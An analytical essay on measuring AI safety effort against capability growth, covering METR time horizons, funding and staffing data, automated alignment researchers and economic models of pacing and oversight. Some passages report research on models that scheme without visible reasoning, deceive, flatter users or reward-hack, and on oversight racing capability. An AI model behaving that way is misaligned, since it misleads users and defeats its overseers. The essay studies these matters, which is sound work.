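| Horizon measurement | Doubling time | Growth per year | Elasticity if effort doubles yearly | Elasticity if effort grows tenfold yearly |
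|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning, since 2019 | about 1 year | 2 times | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| METR, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 0.54 | 1.79 |
| METR, since 2023, older tasks | 165.3 days | 4.6 times | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| METR, since 2023, newer tasks | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 0.36 | 1.19 |
| METR, November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| METR, since 2024, newer tasks | 88.6 days | 17 times | 0.24 | 0.81 |

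The dated rows without a named update come from METR's January 2026 revision. The November figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from The Information. Faisal reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

If effort doubles every year, it grows in exact proportion to capability in the first row and sublinearly in every other row, though the elasticity varies. If effort grows tenfold, the relationship is clearly superlinear at METR's long-run rate, proportional at the rate in the November update, and sublinear at the rate since 2024. Changing the tasks alone lowers the elasticity from 1.50 to 1.19, although METR considers the newer set an improvement and says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

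The first row comes from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Without it, GPT-5.5 and similar models have a time horizon of only about three minutes across 43 benchmarks. The study measures this because models that can do more without visible reasoning are harder to understand and might be more likely to scheme. Someone worried mainly about hidden scheming would have good reason to prefer this slow-growing scale, which gives an elasticity about twice as high as METR's long-run trend does.

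A measurement ceiling, such as the 16-hour limit on METR's earlier tasks, can make the elasticity look higher than it is. Suppose the true horizon rose from 8 hours to 64 in a year, but the measured horizon rose only from 8 to 16. If safety effort doubled over that year, the true elasticity would be 0.33 and the measured one would be 1. METR has since added longer tasks, which should reduce this problem, but models will presumably exceed the limit of those as well.

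Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant gap wouldn't affect the elasticity, because dividing every horizon by 33 only changes the unit. A growing gap would, and Naam claims the gap is growing, because real task lengths at OpenAI increased much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. If that continues, safety effort will have a higher elasticity against real work than against METR's tasks, but four months of data from one company can't establish that.

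### Grounds for preferring one scale

A scale seems natural if capability follows a simple trend on it, which is one possible reason to prefer it. Several of these scales meet that condition. METR found that an exponential curve fits horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The frontier on ECI has advanced in a straight line since late 2024. Epoch AI fits the index without using release dates or training compute, so the straight line over time is an empirical finding, although Naam suggests that the index's design reflects exponential growth.

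That regularity shows which measures we can forecast, but not whether to measure a horizon in hours or in doublings, which amounts to taking its logarithm. If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms grow linearly, and both descriptions are equally accurate. Yet effort that doubles every year is concave in the horizon but convex in its logarithm.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five index points match one doubling of the horizon also fits only part of the record well. At 14 index points a year, the rule implies 2.8 doublings a year, or sevenfold growth, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023 on the newer tasks. But METR's rate since 2024 implies only about 3.4 points per doubling. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up by 90 percent on its index in April 2024 and by 40 percent on METR's horizon in October of that year. If the rule held throughout, the two speed-ups would be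 the same size.

A regularity that involved safety directly would be more useful. Suppose two models have the same index score, but one used ten times as much training compute. If they need the same safety work, the index is a better horizontal axis than compute. If the model that used more compute needs more safety work, compute contains information that the index misses. Such comparisons could give evidence for one scale over another, which trends over time can't do. They would show which ordering of systems best predicts the safety requirement, but not how far apart the systems should be on the scale.

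A stronger reason to prefer a scale is that it tracks harm closely, since safety standards exist to limit harm. Potential damage ranks first by this criterion. Among the scales that have been measured, task horizon arguably comes next, because a system that can complete long tasks can do more before anyone intervenes. But METR's tasks are mostly ones a computer can check. In its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. If causing a catastrophe takes the kind of judgment needed to design a useful evaluation, horizons on checkable tasks will rise faster than danger does, and safety effort will look less superlinear against task horizon than it would against danger.

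Potential damage is in principle the best capability scale for testing the claim that more dangerous systems need disproportionately more safety work. But its growth rate is too uncertain to support a measured elasticity yet. If safety effort doubled each year, its elasticity with respect to potential damage would be 1.7 if damage grew by half each year, and 0.3 if damage grew tenfold each year. Even with a perfect record of safety effort, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is becoming would disagree about the shape of the curve relating effort to damage.

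Regulators have chosen scales that they can check. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, uses compute, revenue and damage for different purposes. It sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, places extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars, and defines catastrophic risk partly by whether an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars of property.

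These thresholds depend only on how models are ordered. The same models exceed 10²⁵ operations whether a regulator records compute, its square or its logarithm, so the use of compute in law does not support any particular spacing. The threshold does have to be revised, however, because at fivefold growth a year frontier models go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 17 months.

The spacing of a scale would matter if a law tied the amount of safety work to it, for example by requiring developers to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety. Suppose the share was right at the start and revenue kept multiplying by 3⅓ each year. After three years, the mandated spending would have risen 37-fold. That would be more than four times the amount needed if the need had doubled each year, but less than 4 percent of it if the need had grown tenfold each year.

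## Whether safety effort should be counted in people, compute or money

People, compute and money don't increase in proportion to the safety research they produce, and AI systems that do research can replace one of these inputs with another. The same safety requirement can therefore follow a different growth curve in each unit.

### Overlapping research

Twice as many researchers rarely produce twice as much. They repeat each other's experiments, spend time coordinating, and move on to weaker ideas once colleagues have taken the best ones. A simple way to represent this is

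$$Q = N^{\lambda},$$

where N is the number of researchers, Q is the effective research they produce in a year, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, 100 researchers produce 10 units and 400 produce 20, so twice the research takes four times the people. Now suppose each unit of capability requires another 10 units of effective research.

| Capability | Effective research required | Researchers required | Researchers added by this step |
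|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 300 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 500 |
| 4 | 40 | 1,600 | 700 |

Plotted against capability, the requirement is a straight line when measured in effective research but a convex curve when measured in headcount. In general, the elasticity in people equals the elasticity in effective research divided by λ. If λ is 0.5, an elasticity of 0.6 in effective research becomes 1.2 in people, so the same requirement grows more slowly than capability when measured in effective research and faster when measured in people.

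The researcher-year is also an unstable unit because researchers' work overlaps. If a safety problem takes 40 units of effective research, 100 people can solve it in four years, which is 400 researcher-years. Solving it in two years would take 400 people, or 800 researcher-years, because four times as many people do only twice as much effective research per year. Faster progress in capability would therefore raise the requirement in researcher-years by leaving less time, even if every system posed the same problem.

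The exponent λ = 0.5 is an assumption, chosen to give round numbers, and the true value could be much closer to 1. METR's investigation of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But that finding is about capability research, where researchers get better feedback than in safety research. If parallel work overlaps equally in both fields, λ cancels out of a comparison between safety staff and capability staff, which is an advantage of measuring both in the same input.

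### Stocks, flows and running costs

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models safety effort as a stock of knowledge. In the model, an AI laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and safety research adds to the stock, which lowers the chance of a later catastrophe. Compute used for safety research early is worth more because it reduces the risk from every system that follows. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent.

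Those starting probabilities are assumptions, but the timing matters when plotting safety effort. A laboratory that followed this plan would spend heavily on safety at first, then less relative to what it spends on customers. Its yearly safety effort could level off while its systems became more dangerous, because it had already done much of the work.

The amount of research needed also depends on how long the knowledge lasts. Suppose developers have 100 units of knowledge, and the total they need grows by 20 units each year. If nothing goes out of date, 20 units of research a year are enough. If a quarter of the knowledge stops applying every year, they need 45 units of research the first year, then 50, then 55.

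The compute needed to run safeguards, by contrast, grows as systems are used more. OpenAI, for example, says its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A hypothetical developer might use 100 units of compute a year on safety research and have the same 20 percent overhead on running its systems. If running them takes 100, 500 and then 2,500 units, total safety compute rises from 120 to 200 to 600 units, while a count of safety researchers would show no increase. Research falls from 83 to 17 percent of that total.

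### What developers and funders spend

A public count in 2025 put the workforce at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. It relied on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, with an intuitive guess for each organization, and it may miss many people who work on safety only some of the time. By 2026, a looser estimate put the number of people working on AI risk at a few thousand. By contrast, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

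The growth rate is less certain than the total. A curve fitted to the 2025 count gives 21 percent a year for technical staff, but the fit uses each organization's current staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are therefore included from 2010 onward, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. Comparing the total with the same author's 2022 estimate of 300 technical staff gives 26 percent a year, which may be too high because the later count covers more organizations.

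The most useful figure for compute comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains that "safety" includes alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluations. The percentage excludes compute used to serve customers, and data from a single week cannot show growth. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, so safety may account for a larger share of staff than of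 compute.

OpenAI's best-known figure for safety effort is its 2023 pledge to give 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never came close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the share at 1 to 2 percent, at most a tenth of the pledge, on the company's oldest hardware.

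Philanthropic funding is easier to track. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
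| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The total more than triples, but some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's billion dollars also covers every catastrophic risk it works on, not just AI. Its public grant lists showed only about 287 million dollars for 2026 by the start of November, although they omit some large grants, including one of 160 million dollars.

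The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and most government funding. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute runs an alignment research fund of over 27 million pounds that pays for some 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

If staff grew by 21 percent in the year that funding grew 3.3-fold, funding per person rose 2.7-fold. Against a capability measure that doubled over the same year, safety effort would have an elasticity of 0.28 in people and 1.71 in money. An analyst could therefore use real figures to report either that safety effort was growing more slowly than capability or that it was growing much faster.

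### Why spending differs from the requirement

These figures all record effort spent, promised or expected. None of them measures required effort.

Funding depends heavily on how much donors have to give. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 because it was only getting started, and its expected $250 million makes up about a fifth of the increase in the table. That part of the increase is due to a new donor, not to systems becoming harder to make safe. Some people in the field also doubt that the field has enough senior researchers to use the new money well.

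Grants are also a poor guide to the work done in a given year. Nvidia's donation to British researchers covers five years, and the German investor Jan Beckers has committed 50 million euros over three to seven years. Counting multi-year grants when funders announce them makes effort appear to jump in one year, though the research happens later.

Inside a company, safety teams compete with other teams for chips and staff. If the reports about Superalignment are right, the team got less compute than its researchers asked for, so the amount it used reflects the company's priorities more than the needs of the problem. A company can also spend less than its systems require because it uses research that others have published. A total across all organizations includes that research, but it also counts duplicated and unsuccessful projects as if they had all been necessary.

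In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous ptd (2026) proposes that developers devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs.

ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, and calls this heavily simplified. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scores 169. The 36 points from there to 205 would multiply the danger by about 147, turning a hack that cost $3 billion to $6 billion into a disaster costing roughly $440 billion to $880 billion. That range includes the $700 billion ptd gives for Chernobyl. The comparison with nuclear plants is a reasonable way to choose a target, but it doesn't show that 25 percent would keep the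 risk from AI at any particular level.

Combining this proposal with Anthropic's figure shows how easily actual spending can be mistaken for required spending. This comparison assumes that both percentages refer to the same pool of compute. If 6 percent is enough today and 25 percent will be needed at 205 points, required safety compute must grow faster than total compute, so its elasticity with respect to total compute is above 1. If today's systems already need 25 percent and Anthropic is underspending, the required share stays constant and the elasticity is exactly 1.

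### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems that do safety research make the choice of unit more important. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of whether models could help alignment research keep up with capability. In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how developers score the model).

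Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip. The score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that the method closed. For example, a method that raised the rate of good behavior from 60 to 90 percent would score 75 percent. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

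The agents' best methods improved behavior on all ten failures, including on tests the agents hadn't used to guide their work, and still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The humans were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the human methods closed 20 percent. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues present the results as evidence for a division of labor in which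 agents find promising methods and people refine them.

They put the cost of an agent at about 4 dollars an hour and paid human researchers 150 dollars an hour. They don't give a total cost, but the inputs to the deception experiment can be roughly compared, assuming each of the six researchers submitted one method and each test took the usual half hour.

| Input | Human researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
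| Researchers' time proposing methods | up to 48 hours | none |
| Pay, or cost of running the agents | up to $7,200 | up to $960 |
| Chip time for training | about 9 hours | about 75 hours |

The human column assumes three training runs per idea, as in the study. Neither column includes the time people spent building the benchmarks and the agents' software, or the compute used to score the results. Even so, the agents replaced up to 48 hours of expert work while using about eight times as much chip time for training, so whether the job became much smaller or much larger depends on whether it is measured in people or compute.

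In another test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Anthropic calls the winning solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But that comparison covers only the ten failures in the study, and the normal procedure has to produce good behavior in far more situations.

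Automation doesn't remove overlap either. In the sycophancy experiments, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique. When the researchers stopped the five agents from reading each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each condition was run only once, so the difference could be chance, but it suggests that parallel agents are more productive when they can share what they learn.

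Automated research will probably need more compute as the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and compute-intensive. If each experiment occupied one chip for three days, 150 experiments would take 10,800 chip-hours instead of 75. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

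### A switch from people to compute

The three systems in the opening example needed 10, 20 and 40 researcher-years of safety work. Suppose agents can do none of the work for system 1, half for system 2 and nine tenths for system 3. Each researcher-year of human work uses one unit of compute for experiments, and the same work by agents uses eight units, roughly the ratio in the deception experiment. A researcher-year costs $300,000 (2,000 hours at $150 an hour), and a unit of compute costs $20,000.

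| System | Researcher-years | Compute | Cost at fixed prices | Cost if compute halves in price with each system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | $4.8 million | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4 | 292 | $7.0 million | $2.7 million |

The safety problem is the same in every column, but from system 1 to system 3 the requirement falls by 60 percent in researcher-years and rises 29-fold in compute. The compute requirement rises faster as the index increases, with the first ten points adding 80 units and the next ten adding 202. In money, the requirement more than doubles at fixed prices but falls by about a sixth if compute keeps getting cheaper.

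Prices also determine when a developer switches from researchers to compute. Replacing a researcher-year takes seven extra units of compute, so the switch saves money once a unit costs less than about 43,000 dollars. If the price of a unit fell from 50,000 to 40,000 dollars, a developer meeting the safety standard as cheaply as possible would need far fewer people, even though its AI systems hadn't changed.

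### Finding a common measure of effort

Converting everything to money at market prices puts salaries and chips in one total, but prices change for reasons unrelated to safety. NVIDIA values its donation of compute at 50 million dollars a year. The growth rates for training compute and training cost given earlier imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. If that continued, the same 50 million dollars would buy about four times as much compute in the fifth year as in the first. Holding prices fixed avoids this problem but requires choosing which year's prices to use.

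Market prices can also be a poor guide to what safety researchers can get. When OpenAI's leadership refused its safety team more chips, the market price of those chips was irrelevant. Similarly, most outside researchers can't buy access to unreleased models.

Another approach adjusts labor for quality, so that an hour of work counts for more if it produces better research. This would distinguish experts from beginners, and it could put people and agents on the same scale. But the weights depend heavily on the comparison. In the deception experiment, the agents' best method closed about four times as much of the gap as the average human method, but only about 1.2 times as much as the best human method.

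Many safety problems also lack a trustworthy score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research on problems that are hard to supervise could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Measured as quality-adjusted labor, such research would count as a large amount of effort even though it might be worthless, or harmful if it led a developer to release an unsafe system. A perfect measure of quality would come close to measuring effort by the safety it achieves. A requirement measured that way would show how much safety is needed, but not the resources needed to achieve it.

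Reporting people and compute separately avoids both conversions and is probably the best basis for collecting evidence, but it leaves required effort without a well-defined single value. System 3 could be made safe with 40 researcher-years and 40 units of compute, or with 4 researcher-years and 292 units, and neither combination is less than the other until someone puts a price on each input. A developer could also emphasize whichever figure looked better. When the two figures agree, they do settle whether the requirement grows faster than capability, without any conversion. If the least amount of compute rose more than in proportion to capability for every fixed number of researchers, and the least number of researchers did the same for every fixed amount of compute, the requirement would be superlinear in both units.

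## Whether the shape of the curve changes any decision

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether it has done enough safety work on that system. It can often find out without knowing whether the requirement is convex.

Suppose the three systems that need 10, 20 and 40 researcher-years of safety work come out a year apart, and the developer has 15, 25 and 35 researcher-years available for them. It can make the first two systems safe enough but not the third, whether one measures capability by the index or by task length.

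The crossing also remains when the unit of effort changes, provided the developer converts both sides. The table uses the earlier assumption that R researcher-years cost R²/50 million dollars.

| System | Required (researcher-years) | Available (researcher-years) | Margin | Required ($ million) | Available ($ million) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | +5 | 2 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | +5 | 8 | 12.5 | +4.5 |
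| 3 | 40 | 35 | −5 | 32 | 24.5 | −7.5 |

The margins have the same signs in both units but different trends. From system 1 to system 2, the surplus is constant in researcher-years but nearly doubles in dollars. The claim "we can't make system 3 safe enough" therefore holds in both units, while "our lead is growing" holds only in dollars. Converting only one side would make the comparison invalid. If the developer valued its 35 researcher-years at a flat $1 million each, it would wrongly conclude that it could afford the $32 million that system 3 requires.

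### Forecasting beyond the data

Hiring and training safety researchers takes years, so a planner often has to budget for a system before anyone has built it. Suppose the planner has data on the three systems and wants to know what a system at 170 index points will need. If task length keeps quadrupling with every ten points, that system will complete 256-hour tasks.

| Forecasting rule | Forecast at 170 points (researcher-years) |
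|---|---|
| Straight line through the last two systems, against the index | 80 |
| Quadratic curve through all three, against the index | 110 |
| Exponential curve through all three, against the index | 160 |
| Straight line through the last two systems, against hours | 440 |

The exponential curve gives 160 on either scale (against hours, the calculation is 10 times the square root of 256), but the two straight lines give different values. The planner has to choose a functional form because "extend the trend" doesn't specify one.

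Knowing which way the curve bends still helps if the scale is named. If the requirement stays convex against the index, it can't fall below the straight line on that scale, so the system will need at least 80 researcher-years. If it stays concave against hours, the system will need at most 440. A planner with a budget of 60 researcher-years can conclude that it is too small, and one with 500 that it is enough. A planner with 200 needs to know more about the curve. These bounds don't allow for a jump of the kind the alignment difficulty scale describes, which could put the requirement well above 440.

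### A safety threshold in units of capability

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build a crossing point into a model of two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Meanwhile a safety threshold X advances at a fixed rate g, between zero and one. If A is the capability of the leading firm, the distance above safety is

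$$D = A - X, \qquad X_t = X_0 + gt.$$

There is no risk of disaster while D is zero or negative. Above zero, the risk rises or stays the same as D increases. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Subtracting X from A requires a shared unit, so X has to be a level of capability, such as that of the most capable system that current safety methods can handle. Whether A exceeds X is then the same on every scale, but the size of the difference, D, depends on the scale. Suppose A and X are 4 and 3, and later 6 and 5. D is 1 both times, so if risk depends only on D, the risk is the same. An analyst who squared the capability scale would get differences of 7 and then 11, and the same rule would make the later situation more dangerous.

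Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing strategy that mostly uses the sign of D. Firms that are level with each other race below the threshold and advance at rate g once they reach it. If they are above it, their strategy also depends on the size of D. They pause until safety catches up if they are slightly above the threshold, but race if they are far enough above it, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and exposure to disaster.

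Whether firms will follow the strategy also depends on rates. Suppose each unit of a firm's capability raises the logarithm of its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by β. The results below assume that the risk of disaster is a constant rate λ above the threshold.

| Disaster rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
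| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing everywhere is not |

These results assume that each firm's strategy depends only on the current positions. With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.9, universal racing and lasting joint pacing are both possible if safety advances at half of racing speed (g = 0.5). If g rises to 0.6, the upper cutoff falls to 0.8, which is below λ, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. If g is only 0.05, the lower cutoff is 0.95, which is above λ, and lasting joint pacing is impossible.

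Converting capability to a smaller unit, as from hours to minutes, doesn't change the cutoffs, because the speeds rise by the same factor by which α and β fall. A nonlinear rescaling would require new formulas.

We can't use the model to find out whether safety requirements are convex, because the answer is one of its inputs. Keeping D at zero always takes one unit of safety per unit of capability, so the requirement is a straight line. If each further unit of the threshold took more research than the last, a constant research effort would move the threshold ever more slowly. The shape of the requirement therefore matters through its effect on g. A government needs the current value of g to judge whether firms can pace themselves this year, and a forecast of g to judge whether pacing will last.

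### The knowledge that holds a hazard constant

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Capability is an index F that runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The hazard, or rate at which catastrophe strikes per month, is

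$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here h(F) is the danger of operating a system at level F, k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard.

In Gan's scenario, the final system's operating hazard without any safety knowledge is 2.82 a month, and the limit is 0.0492. S therefore has to reach at least ln(2.82/0.0492), or about 4.05. With all compute devoted to safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows a 12-month delay, so 30 months are available. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, it would be impossible to keep both promises.

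This test compares one system's requirement with the time available, so re-spacing the index between its two endpoints can't change the result. The inputs are much less reliable than the logic, because Gan fits them to the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and doesn't present them as estimates.

To find the whole requirement curve, hold the operating hazard at its initial level. That means setting h(F)e^(−S) equal to h(0), which gives

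$$S(F) = \ln\frac{h(F)}{h(0)}.$$

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives explicit formulas for the same scenario. Substituting them yields

$$S(F) = 4.50\,F + 0.144\,t_0(F),$$

where t₀(F) is the month in which full-speed development reaches level F. The coefficient on F combines the assumed rise in danger per unit of capability with the assumed rise in research speed as models improve.

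Progress along the index accelerates, so t₀ rises quickly at first and then levels off, which makes S concave in F. But we could just as well label each system by the month in which full-speed development reaches it, divided by 18. This index also runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the systems in the same order.

| Index | Halfway system | S added in first half | S added in second half | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
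| Gan's F | reached in month 15.1 | 4.42 | 2.67 | concave |
| Month reached, divided by 18 | reached in month 9 | 2.09 | 5.00 | convex |

Total required knowledge is 7.09 in both rows. The unit of safety also affects the shape of the curve. If we measure protection by e^S, the factor by which knowledge divides the hazard, the requirement follows a convex curve on Gan's index, rising from 1 to about 83 and then 1,200.

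The standard also affects the shape of the curve. At the regulator's limit, which is about 21 times the initial hazard, systems need no safety knowledge until F is about 0.29. The requirement then rises to 1.38 at the halfway point and 4.05 at the end. Someone with only the starting, halfway and final values would call the curve convex, although it is flat at first and concave afterward.

Gan's general results still hold when the index is re-spaced, because they allow any reasonable functions for research productivity and hazard, which can be adjusted to fit the new spacing. The numerical scenario depends more on the spacing. It assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second half of the index, but in the re-spaced version of the same scenario, the second half contains about 94 percent. An analyst who adopted the monthly index but kept "three quarters" would change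 the forecast.

### The race between oversight and capability

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. They include a race between software capability A and oversight S, which here means capability in alignment, control and monitoring. A fixed share θ of the automated research workforce goes to oversight and the rest to capability:

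$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1-\beta}\big((1-\theta)kA\big)^{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = c_S S^{1-\beta_S}\big(\theta kA\big)^{\lambda_S}.$$

The workforce is kA, so better software supplies more research labor. The exponents λ and λ_S measure the returns to that labor, β and β_S measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c and c_S are constants. Let ε = λ − β. When ε is positive, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists who use such models treat that date as the point where the model breaks down.

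Theorem 6.3 describes what happens to S as the date approaches. Multiplying the second equation by β_S S^(β_S − 1) shows that S^(β_S) grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ_S). Capability grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+ε). Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{d\,S^{\beta_S}}{dA} \propto A^{\lambda_S-\varepsilon-1}.$$

If λ_S is less than ε, the integral converges and S stops at a finite level while A goes to infinity. If they are equal, S grows without limit, but only logarithmically in A when β_S is 1. If λ_S is greater than ε, then near the explosion

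$$S \propto A^{(\lambda_S-\varepsilon)/\beta_S}.$$

Li and colleagues use ε = 0.39 in their illustrations. With invented values of λ_S = 1.5 and β_S = 1, S grows as A^1.11. The ratio S/A then grows without limit as A^0.11, so oversight outgrows capability. Somebody who measured capability by A² would instead use the ratio S/A², which shrinks to zero as A^(−0.89), and would report that capability was outgrowing oversight.

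Whether S goes to infinity doesn't depend on which power of A one chooses. This result is limited, because oversight measured by a test score with a maximum of 100 would always be finite, and oversight that grew without limit could still be too little if the requirement grew faster.

Li and colleagues warn that treating S/A as a measure of whether oversight is adequate is "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". It is better to compare S, the available oversight, with the oversight required at capability A. Suppose the requirement grows as A^1.05. That is superlinear, but available oversight grows as A^1.11 and eventually overtakes it. Measuring capability by A² instead changes the exponents to 0.525 and 0.555, and oversight still overtakes the requirement. The long-run outcome depends on which exponent is larger, not on whether the requirement's exponent is above 1.

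The long run may also be too far away to guide decisions. If available oversight starts at a tenth of what is required, closing the gap with exponents of 1.11 and 1.05 requires A to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.06), or about 17 orders of magnitude. A developer facing that gap should care far more about how unsafe its next system is than about whether available or required oversight grows faster in the long run.

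In the theorem, changing the fixed share θ changes the dates and levels, but usually not the long-run result for S/A. The exception is when λ_S − β_S equals ε, because the share then determines the final ratio. If the two fields also have identical exponents and constants, raising the oversight share from 6 to 25 percent makes the final ratio about ten times larger. In the other cases, safety budgets could still matter, because a larger share could get enough oversight in place before a particular system arrives.

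### Pacing, timing and budgets

A decision to change the pace of development slightly can rest on comparing the current value of a month with a threshold, which doesn't require a full forecast. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in cumulative hazard from delaying the end of development by one month. Three competing laboratories stop slowing down when this value falls to 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that sets one research share for all three, they would keep slowing down until it fell to 0.25 points.

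The shape of the curve does affect decisions about a large change of pace. Setting the value of a month equal to the threshold identifies a laboratory's best choice only if that value rises as the laboratory puts more compute into capability research. If full-speed development takes 9 months, the value of a month peaks when research uses 16 percent of compute and falls beyond that. A laboratory that used the comparison to justify staying at 50 percent would be at a minimum of its payoff, and would do better to slow almost to a halt or go as fast as it could. The curvature that matters here is measured against the share of compute, which has a true zero and doesn't depend on a capability index.

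A regulator needs still more information to decide when safety research should happen. A pause helps if the knowledge gained removes more future hazard than the pause adds, so the regulator has to estimate all the remaining danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan finds that if safety research stays equally productive and its results keep their value, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive over the period but half of what researchers learn early stops applying, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2.

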